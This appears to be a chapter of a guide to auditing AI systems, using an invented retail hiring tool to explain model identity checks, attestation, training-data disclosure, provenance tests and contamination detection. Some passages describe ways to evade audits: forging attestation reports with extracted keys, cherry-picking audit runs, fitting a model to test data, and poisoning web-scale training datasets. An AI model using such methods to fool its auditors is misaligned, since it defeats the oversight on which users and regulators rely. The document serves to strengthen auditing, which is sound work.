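Hosting services can also make it harder to establish which model is being audited. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose the numerical precision of each model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on the two services. Amazon's service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

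One person scored all the providers. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so another rater might reach different totals. The benchmarking result depends heavily on interpretation, because only one of the six providers counted as restricting benchmarking, Cohere, does so explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services for competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Counting only explicit bans would raise the number that permit it from three to eight. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. But they reflect only public information, and a large customer may learn more under a private contract.

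The broader clauses pose some risk to auditors. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The risk is probably small for an auditor who tests a retailer's hiring tool, since they are not building a rival model, but it grows if they publish a comparison of several providers' models. Written permission to test and to publish the results is worth getting before the audit starts.

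### Why providers keep some changes quiet

Security is the best reason for a provider to withhold details. If someone discovers a prompt that gets past a safety filter, the provider may need to block it within hours. A full description of the fix would show attackers which method had worked, and they could try it on other services. Providers also have commercial reasons. Cai and colleagues describe how a company could save money by quietly substituting a smaller or quantised model, or send requests to a different version when the usual one is overloaded. Abraham and Bucknall, who propose triggers for compulsory disclosure, expect providers to resist them because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and loss of flexibility.

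The security argument justifies keeping the content of a fix secret, at least for a while, but it is a much weaker reason to hide that anything changed. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that providers record changes to their filtering and sampling policies in a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A provider could disclose that it replaced a filter at 14:05 on Tuesday and show the filter itself only to authorised auditors. The retailer would then know to rerun its tests.

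### How hashes and signatures work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. With the common function SHA-256, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same digest, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same digest. An auditor who has the model's weights can compute a digest in January and again in June, and if the two match, the files are identical.

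A digest identifies a file but gives no information about how the model behaves. Rounding the weights to 8 bits produces a completely different digest, even if the answers hardly change. A larger difficulty is that the provider of a closed model will not hand over the file. The provider can publish a digest, but a customer cannot check that the server is running the matching weights. The host Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest form of version naming they found. This prevents confusion between versions, but a customer who sees only the API must still trust Replicate to run the version it names.

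A company can sign a model file's digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved that exact file and that nobody has altered it since. The company can still sign and serve a different file later.

### How attestation works

Attestation addresses the question that hashes and signatures leave open, which is what the server is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that even the data centre's operator cannot read or alter what is inside. For a model with secret weights, it could work like this:

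1. The provider starts its serving software inside the protected environment.
2. The chip computes a digest of that software as it loads.
3. The software loads the weights, computes their digest and adds it to a report.
4. The chip signs the report with a key that software cannot extract.
5. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that both digests match the approved values. The auditor can also require the report to include a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.

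The auditor can trust the digest in step 3 only if the code that computed it is open to inspection. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes this arrangement, with an open-source server and proprietary weights.

The same hardware can run the audit itself. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the auditor sends encrypted test cases into the protected environment and the provider sends encrypted weights. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the digests of the model and the test to the result. When a customer later uses the model, another protected environment checks that the weights' digest matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't. In the hiring case, this would keep the 400 applications hidden from the provider and the weights hidden from the auditor.

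Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors in a protected environment. They report that this cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip (GPU), but their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for the GPU, imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost ratio for ordinary processors without the protected environment.

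Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. Cai and colleagues found that total output on one GPU with built-in protection fell by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests, though the first word took 16 percent longer to arrive. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for several GPUs at once as a limit in 2025, but the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips extends to the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The main obstacle now is that a provider has to choose to offer attestation and let outsiders inspect enough of its serving software.

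### What attestation leaves open

A report that covers only the weights would miss the change of classifier that led the tool to reject former soldiers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes that the report also cover the serving code, sampling settings, filtering policies and time. Even then, the report mostly shows how the system started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to a tool that judges funding applications, treats a valid report as evidence that the system was launched with approved software. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved digests, and trust in the manufacturer.

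That trust has limits. Imamura cites an attack in which researchers extracted signing keys by tapping a machine's memory connection with equipment costing under $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge reports. The attack requires physical access, so Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the machine that runs the audit. If the manufacturer withdraws trust in a version of the chip's software, certificates issued under that version stop verifying, and someone has to rerun the audit on a repaired machine.

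Attestation also does not prevent a developer from choosing which results to show. It could run twenty audits and show a customer only the best one, and the signature would still be valid. Imamura proposes that the customer specify in advance which audit it requires.

Cryptographers are working on methods that don't need special hardware. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses the example of an insurance company that must convince customers it still uses the model that passed an audit. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the model secret but prevents the company from later claiming it committed to a different one. Each answer then comes with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. In the workflow described, the company sees the audit data before committing, so it could fit a model to the test. An auditor should insist that the company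 publish the commitment before it sees the data.

Such proofs are still too slow for routine use with large language models, so some researchers propose spot checks. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends queries that look like any other customer's. After the reply, it reveals its identity and demands a proof. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers fine-tuned models like the vendor's, the provider records intermediate results inside the network, and the customer recomputes a chosen part on protected hardware. Without the provider's cooperation, the auditor can only run statistical tests on the model's outputs.

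### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | A promise, with legal consequences for breaking it | Whether anyone would notice a breach | Bargaining power |
| Content hash | That two files are identical | Which file the server is running | Very little, for someone who has the file |
| Signed model file | Who approved the file, and that it is unaltered | Which file the server is running | Keeping the signing key safe |
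| Running open weights | The exact weights, precision and code, for whoever runs them | Whether outsiders can trust the operator | Hardware, staff and perhaps a weaker model |
| Hardware attestation | To an outsider, which measured code and weights are loaded | Behaviour, and anything the report does not cover | A small loss of speed and the provider's cooperation |

If the vendor stays with a closed model, the realistic choice is a contract that names a snapshot, forbids substitution, and requires notice of changes to weights, precision, and filters. If the provider refuses these terms, the retailer can at least require the vendor to use a snapshot and pass on any notice it receives.

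A vendor that runs an open-weight model has much more control. It can keep the same weights and serving software for years and let the auditor compute the digests directly. Attestation would let the retailer check this without relying on the vendor's word. I expect many vendors would find the extra work hard to justify commercially for a tool that rejects 700 people a month, but a public agency that decides on benefits has a stronger case for demanding it.

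### An identity record for the hiring tool

The record below uses invented values for the retailer's tool. The last column shows how the auditor knows each fact, because a value from a log is better evidence than one from a sales document. The auditor should check the entries before and after the test, in case something changes during it. The audit report should also list the unknown entries, since a later comparison cannot rule out changes in them.

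| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time of test | 12 January 2027, 09:05 to 11:40 UTC | Auditor's log |
| Tool and use | Release 4.2, entry-level jobs | Vendor's release notes |
| Host | Provider's own API, European region | Request log |
| Model requested | screen-ft-2026-11-03, fine-tuned from base-2026-08-14 | Vendor's code and training record |
| Model returned | screen-ft-2026-11-03 in all 400 replies | Reply log |
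| System fingerprints | Four values, listed in an annex | Reply log |
| Digest of weights | Unavailable | Provider declined the request |
| Numerical precision | Unknown | Provider does not disclose it |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, limit of 300 tokens, seed 12345 | Request log |
| System prompt | Version 17, digest in annex | Auditor's computation |
| Retrieved documents | Job description and October 2026 hiring policy, digests in annex | Auditor's computation |
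| Vendor's filter | Version 2.1, removes names and photographs | Vendor's code |
| Provider's filters | Active, version unknown, no blocked replies in the test | Provider's documentation and reply log |
| Scoring rule | Cut-off of 70; a missing score goes to a recruiter | Vendor's code and retailer's settings |
| Test cases | 400 applications, digest in annex | Auditor's computation |

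## Finding out where the training data came from

The identity record for the hiring tool lists its base model, base-2026-08-14, but contains nothing about that model's training data. The provider's published information is the easiest evidence to get but the weakest, because outsiders can seldom check it. An auditor can learn a little more by testing whether one model derives from another. The strongest evidence would be a proof that a particular set of data produced the model's exact weights.

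### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A 2026 edition does not appear to have come out yet.

Companies changed less than the fall suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Still, some companies did stop disclosing some information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

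Twenty indicators concern data, and companies tended to do poorly on most of them. They cover, for example, the five largest sources of each kind of data, the mix of languages, and whether any third party has direct access to the data. A separate indicator covers whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and its tests. No company did this adequately, so an auditor cannot rely on a provider's published scores as evidence that the model does well on unfamiliar cases.

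A point on the index can also be of little use to an auditor. For example, the crawling indicator requires a company to name its web crawler and explain how websites can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards Anthropic that point, but a crawler's name does not reveal which sites it visited.

### What developers have to publish

Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. One aim of the summary, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), is to help companies that build on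 a model, such as the hiring tool's vendor, judge how diverse its training data are.

The required detail depends on the type of data:

- *Amount.* The provider picks one of three bands for text: under a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It does not have to reveal the mix of sources.
- *Public datasets.* It names and links each large one, meaning a dataset with more than 3 percent of the public data for text, images or another type of content.
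- *Crawled websites.* It lists the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- *Private data.* It states whether it has licences from rightsholders. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
- *Other models.* It names any model already on the EU market that it modified or used to generate training data.

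The notice is confusing about how websites must be disclosed. The main text requires only that the list be described "in a summarised narrative form", while a footnote and the template require the websites' names. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was also unclear whether the 10 percent applied to each type of content or to all of it together.

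Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies were buying time until enforcement began. Later events fit that explanation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and by early December AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the lab had found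 none, including several of IBM's Granite models, despite IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index.

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems publicly available to people in the state. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists what developers have to describe, including the sources of the data, when they collected it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether they licensed it. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The vendor's screening tool is probably not "publicly available", so the retailer may get at most a California disclosure about the base model.

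Some developers have treated the law as a formality. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic's entire California document shows signs of being written by a chatbot. The content could still be accurate, but an auditor would want to know whether anyone with access to the data had checked it.

### Reading three EU filings

The EU summaries for three models released in the summer of 2026 vary in how much they would help the retailer's auditor. They are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, a model with public weights and data.

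| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; others on GitHub and Hugging Face, unnamed | All large ones, with links |
| Crawled websites | Categories, such as legal and government resources | Categories, and endings such as .com | Crawling reported, no details |
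| Models that generated data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus others unnamed | Types of model, no names | Synthetic data reported, no details |
| Model it was built from | None | "Not applicable" | "N/A" |

Suppose the auditor took the 400 test applications from a public website and wants to know whether they were in the base model's training data. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages released in successive versions. The auditor could search the right version for the website, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not specify which versions they used. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most filings had the same omission and that no provider had named the sites it crawled. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the auditor can conclude only that the applications may have been included. For Apertus, the auditor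 could download the named datasets and search them for the applications.

Even the dates are hard to use. OpenAI writes that the data came from varying periods, "with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", but doesn't say when it collected the rest. It also gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was founded in December 2015. The early material presumably came from someone else's crawl, and an auditor with a right to ask questions should ask who ran it.

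OpenAI states in the filing that it may train on what individuals type into products such as ChatGPT, subject to their settings. If the retailer's recruiters pasted CVs into personal accounts, those CVs might be in the model's training data. The auditor can ask the recruiters about this without the provider's help.

A summary may also fail to distinguish one model from the next. OpenAI uses one description of the types and quantities of training data for GPT-6 Astra and all later releases in that model's life. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) does the same for GPT-5.2. Maynard observes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the size bands often group very different models together. An auditor could not use such a filing to tell whether an update changed the data.

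AI Accountability Lab grades each summary on transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5 received C and D+, and Apertus received B+ and A+. Apertus is not fully reproducible from its filing, in which the provider promised the final code for preparing its text "soon". The grades apply only to the documents, so a good grade is not evidence that a provider listed everything. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the data.

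### Datasheets and bills of materials

The vendor can document its own data in much more detail. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) lists questions about why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses suit it. A datasheet for the 12,000 applications used in fine-tuning should record how many came from each shop, which recruiters made the decisions, and whether the vendor removed anyone from the data.

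An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software in a product, ideally with versions and digests. The common formats SPDX and CycloneDX both support one. If someone finds a serious fault in a dataset, the vendor can search its lists for affected products. But the vendor cannot list anything its suppliers did not disclose. Many developers do not publish even simpler documents. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in which only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the standard description of a model.

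### Testing what a model derives from

A vendor that advertises "our own model" may have trained it from scratch or fine-tuned someone else's. A buyer needs to know which, because a tool built on a popular open model may share any weakness researchers discover in that model. The base model's licence may also forbid some uses, and a public agency's rules may exclude some suppliers.

A hidden common origin can also make a safeguard fail. Suppose the retailer buys a second screening tool and rejects applicants only when both tools do. Each tool wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, both tools will wrongly reject 1 percent of qualified applicants. If the tools share a base model, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could be as high as 10 percent, in which case the second tool would not prevent any wrongful rejections.

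With access to both sets of weights, an auditor can test for shared origin quite reliably. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that developers start training from random weights. The neurons in one layer of a network could come in any order without changing what the network computes, as long as the connections to the next layer change to match. Two models that started separately therefore have no reason to put similar neurons in the same positions. A simplified version of the test works like this:

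1. The auditor measures how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. They shuffle the neurons of one model, adjust the connections so that it still gives the same answers, and measure the similarity again.
3. They repeat this 999 times. If the original order gives a higher similarity than every shuffle, the chance of such a result for two models that started separately is 1 in 1,000.

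Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. A dishonest vendor could shuffle a model's neurons to hide its origin, so a second version of the test first matches neurons that respond in similar ways. This version also traced parts of a small Llama model to the larger model that Meta had cut down to make it, though without an exact probability.

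Most vendors will offer only an API, so the auditor has to compare the model's answers with those of its possible parent, the model it may have been derived from. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena sent the same prompts to both models and checked whether they agreed more often than unrelated models did. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of those the method flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and it identified 80 to 90 percent of all such models. The largest had about 4 billion weights, so the accuracy for much larger commercial models is uncertain. The hiring tool returns only a score, which carries far less information than text, so the auditor would need the vendor's permission to query the fine-tuned model directly.

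A shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can also mislead auditors about a model's origin, because developers can reuse a tokenizer and still train their own weights. The Swiss National AI Institute discloses that the tokenizer for Apertus builds on one from the French company Mistral. An auditor might wrongly suspect from this that Apertus was a modified Mistral model.

Through distillation, a developer can also train a new model on an older one's answers without reusing the older model's weights. The weight test would correctly find that the two started separately, even if the new model had learned to behave like the older one. OpenAI reports that it did not fine-tune GPT-6 Astra from an earlier model, but that three earlier GPT models generated some of its training data. An auditor should therefore ask which weights the developer started from and which models generated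 any of the training data.

### Proving which data produced the weights

A provider could give an auditor a dataset and a model's final weights and claim that training on the dataset produced the weights. Training the model again would test this claim, but that is far too expensive for a leading model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed a cheaper way to check training, in which the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and a verifier repeats short stretches of training between them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focused on the data itself and introduced the idea of a proof of training data.

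The trainer hands over a transcript, which contains the data in order, the training settings and the saved versions, called checkpoints. The verifier then makes several checks:

- The trainer must have committed to a random seed in advance. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so the trainer cannot pick them later to fit a false story.
- The verifier retrains some segments and checks that each one ends close to the next checkpoint.
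- The verifier looks for traces of recent learning. A model temporarily predicts examples better just after training on them. If the transcript places a batch of documents just before a checkpoint and the model predicts them no better than documents it has not yet reached, the trainer probably never used them.

The third check takes little compute because the verifier only runs the checkpoints on samples of the data. In experiments, mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, the checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning. However, they are statistical tests and are not guaranteed to catch new attacks.

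Retraining a random sample of segments from a training run will probably expose a provider that lied about much of its data, but it can easily miss a small lie. Suppose an auditor divides a run into 1,000 segments and retrains 20 at random, using about 2 percent of the original compute. The auditor has an 88 percent chance of picking at least one misreported segment if the provider lied about 100 of them, but only a 2 percent chance if it lied about one. In a run of 17 trillion tokens, one segment holds 17 billion, more than enough room for a few hundred undisclosed documents. Extra documents in an otherwise honest segment might also change the weights too little to be distinguished from rounding differences between chips.

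*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a way to stop rounding differences between GPUs from changing the result of training. The trainer records certain rounding decisions, and an auditor with a different type of GPU follows them to get exactly the same weights. The paper demonstrates this on an image model and a small version of GPT-2. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run, so checking takes at least as much computation as training did.

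Zero-knowledge proofs could give an auditor certainty about the training data without revealing the data or the model. The trainer publishes cryptographic commitments to both, then a mathematical proof that correct training on the data produced the model. *Kaizen* (2024) does this for neural networks. For an image model with 10 million weights, proving a single training step on 16 examples took 15 minutes. Anyone could check the resulting 1.63-megabyte proof in 130 milliseconds. At that speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take almost three years, and a model with 100 billion weights is 10,000 times larger.

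Later work is faster because it proves less. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a language model to a dataset that a trusted authority has signed. It takes only a few seconds for models of up to 8 billion weights because it does not prove each training step. This might satisfy a hospital regulator that wants to know whether a model is tied to an approved set of records, but it should not satisfy an auditor who suspects that the provider also used other data.

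Protected hardware is the more likely route for large models. Attestation can show which weights a server has loaded, and it can also cover a training run if the chips sign a report linking the digests of the data, the training code and the finished weights. *Atlas* (2025), a framework from researchers at Intel, combines such reports with a public log to record a model's history from dataset to release. The provider has to set this up before training starts, and training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips. Attestation would be far easier for the vendor's fine-tuning run, which covers 12 million tokens, if the provider's training service offered it.

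### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if a provider could prove that it trained the model only on a given list of files, the auditor would not necessarily know what the files contained or who wrote them. A page saved from the web may be a copy of a private document or the output of another model. If an earlier model generated the data, the auditor would also need proof of what that model was trained on, and so on for any models whose output it learned from.

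The proof would also not show that the data suited the task. The vendor could prove that it fine-tuned on exactly the 12,000 applications, and the tool would still have learned the recruiters' preference for a nearby college. A list of files does not show what the model learned from them. Determining whether access to the data makes hidden behaviour easier to find requires tests of the model itself.

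A proof that the list of training data is complete would help an auditor check for contamination by searching the list for the test applications. Without that proof, a search that finds nothing might only mean that the provider left them out.

### Why developers keep the data secret

Developers have a strong financial reason not to disclose where their training data came from. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion in 2025. AI Accountability Lab reviewed the EU summaries in August 2026 and found that none mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Naming such a source could give plaintiffs evidence against the company. The EU rule exists partly to give rightsholders that evidence, so fear of lawsuits is a weak justification for the secrecy.

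The trade-secret argument is stronger, since choosing and cleaning data takes skill and money. xAI made this argument when it sued to block AB 2013, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the court accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too general. For instance, xAI had not claimed that its cleaning methods were distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A company with a better-prepared case could therefore still succeed. xAI appealed, and as of 28 November 2026 the appeals court had not published a decision.

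Some disclosure demands may also be impractical. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticises a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they used, arguing that this information often does not exist. This is a fair objection to listing the owner of every web page, but it does not excuse leaving out the version of Common Crawl, which a developer must have known to download it.

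Security is another reason for not disclosing sources. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could buy expired web addresses that appear in public lists of training images and put new content there. They could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two large datasets for $60. A precise list of the sites a provider will crawl next would help such an attacker much more than a list of those it crawled last year, unless the provider plans to collect from the same sites again.

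The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs more transparency because large technology companies control what outsiders can learn about AI systems. But an auditor does not need the training data to be published. The auditor could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, or send the 400 applications to protected hardware that compares them with the data and returns only the number of close matches. The written agreement that the AI Act requires between vendor and provider would be a natural place to ask for either arrangement.

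Confidential inspection has already been tried in a lawsuit. In 2024, OpenAI let lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* search its training data on machines it controlled. The lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results. An auditor should therefore insist on keeping a copy of the search results and getting a signed statement of which datasets the search covered.

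A vendor can avoid most of these negotiations by building on a fully open model. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes the model as one of the largest whose training data, code and development process outsiders can inspect. Public weights alone are not enough. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights, yet they averaged only about 30 on the transparency index. An open model may perform worse than the best closed ones, but screening applications for entry-level jobs may not need the best. The vendor could fine-tune Apertus on the same 12,000 applications and run the auditor's 400 through it. If it wrongly rejected no more applications than the current tool's 40, and did no worse for older applicants or other groups, the retailer would have little reason to keep paying for a model with undisclosed training data.

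## Testing whether the model has already seen the test

If the vendor built the hiring tool on Apertus, the auditor could search the named datasets for the 400 test applications. With most commercial models, nobody outside the provider can do that search. The auditor can instead look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has seen the test, or use test cases it cannot have seen. Fresh cases give much firmer results for an audit like this one, though researchers have put a lot of work into detecting signs that a model has seen a test.

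### How much memorised answers inflate a score

Take a model that answers 90 percent of a test's questions correctly and had memorised 30 percent of them. If it gets every memorised question right, the other 60 points come from the 70 percent of questions that were new to it:

accuracy on new questions = (0.90 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.857

The accuracy on new questions is about 86 percent. A drop of 4 points sounds small, but it means over 40 percent more errors.

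The calculation assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest, which may be wrong. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data. If the model would have got 95 percent of the leaked questions right without having seen them, it would score 88.5 percent on a fresh test of the same difficulty. A bigger problem is that auditors rarely know what share of the questions leaked.

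*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured that share for four models with public weights. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if all of it matched, including the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the typo "examble", and 80 percent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9 percent of HumanEval and under 1 percent of GSM8K.

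When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised. On GSM8K, the adjustment cut ERNIE's score from 91 to 17. But ERNIE recited 80 percent of the GSM8K questions, and it answered about 86 percent of the rest correctly. Either ERNIE is fairly good at school maths or it had also memorised questions that it failed to recite.

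Searching for copied text can miss other kinds of contamination, even with full access to the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a mid-sized model on reworded test questions raised its score to GPT-4's level, yet the usual overlap checks missed the rewording. It also describes prediction tests whose outcomes are already in the training data. In hiring, this could happen if a model is tested on whether an applicant will stay two years and its training data include a later online profile that gives the answer.

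### How membership inference works

Few models reproduce a test so directly, so researchers have developed statistical tests for subtler signs that a model has seen it. Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where simply being included can be sensitive.

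For a language model, a simple version works like this:

1. *Score.* The auditor runs the text through the model and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the loss. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if every token had a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they trained on.
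2. *Correction.* Some texts are easy to predict for any model, such as "I am a hard-working team player". One method, Zlib, therefore divides the loss by the size of the text after compression. Another subtracts the loss of a second model.
3. *Threshold.* The auditor flags every text whose corrected loss is below a chosen value.
4. *Error rates.* The auditor tries the method on texts whose status is known. The true positive rate is the share of training texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts it flags. A looser threshold raises both.

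Researchers often summarise the results for all thresholds in one number, the AUC. This is the chance that the method rates a random training text as more suspicious than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

### What controlled experiments found

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. One reason is that developers train language models on huge amounts of text and usually use each document only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Another is that unseen text can overlap with the training data. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles held out of training also appeared somewhere in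 the training data. Earlier studies reported better results, but they compared old training texts with newer texts from outside the training data, so their methods were probably detecting the difference in dates.

The five methods might have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using a method that needs far more computation. They trained over 4,000 small language models. For each model under test, they used 128 others, each trained on a random half of the candidate texts. About 64 of these had been trained on any given text and 64 had not, and the method checks which group the tested model resembles. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, where a model is trained on each text once and the amount of data suits its size. It reached 0.75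 for a model trained once on an unusually small dataset, and 0.80 for one trained ten times on its data. Of the 1,000 texts the method rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, compared with about half of all candidates. The method's answer for a single text could also change with the random order of training.

No auditor could train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these results are about as good as one can expect for ordinary web text that a model has seen once. Other kinds of data can be much easier to detect. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion weights and fully public training data. They matched the seen and unseen texts in wording and, where they could, in quality and date. Two methods tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, and one of them was Zlib, which is among the oldest and simplest.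 But for purpose-built sets of maths exercises, the more effective methods averaged 0.86. Repetition in training does not seem to explain the difference, because the models had seen some of these exercises only once or twice.

Job applications probably resemble web text more than maths exercises. But the vendor may have trained the model on its 12,000 applications several times during fine-tuning, which would make them easier to detect.

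Shi and colleagues also showed that the results depend heavily on how well the compared texts are matched. When they stopped matching the texts, one method's AUC on a collection of maths web pages rose by 0.42, while Zlib's fell by 0.31. An auditor who compares the 400 applications with a convenient set of newer ones could therefore err in either direction.

### Why one positive result proves little

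Even a method with few false alarms can be wrong most of the time when it flags a text. Imagine an auditor who checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data. The method flags 5 percent of training texts and 1 percent of the others, so it flags 5 of the 100 and 9 of the remaining 900. Only 5 of the 14 flagged texts were in the training data:

chance of membership = (0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.36

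A negative result is even less informative. The method misses 95 of the 100 training texts, so a negative result lowers the chance that a text was in the training data only from 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

This calculation assumes a 1 percent false alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model. The auditor would need to know how the model would treat a text if the developer had left it out of the training data, which would require retraining the model without it.

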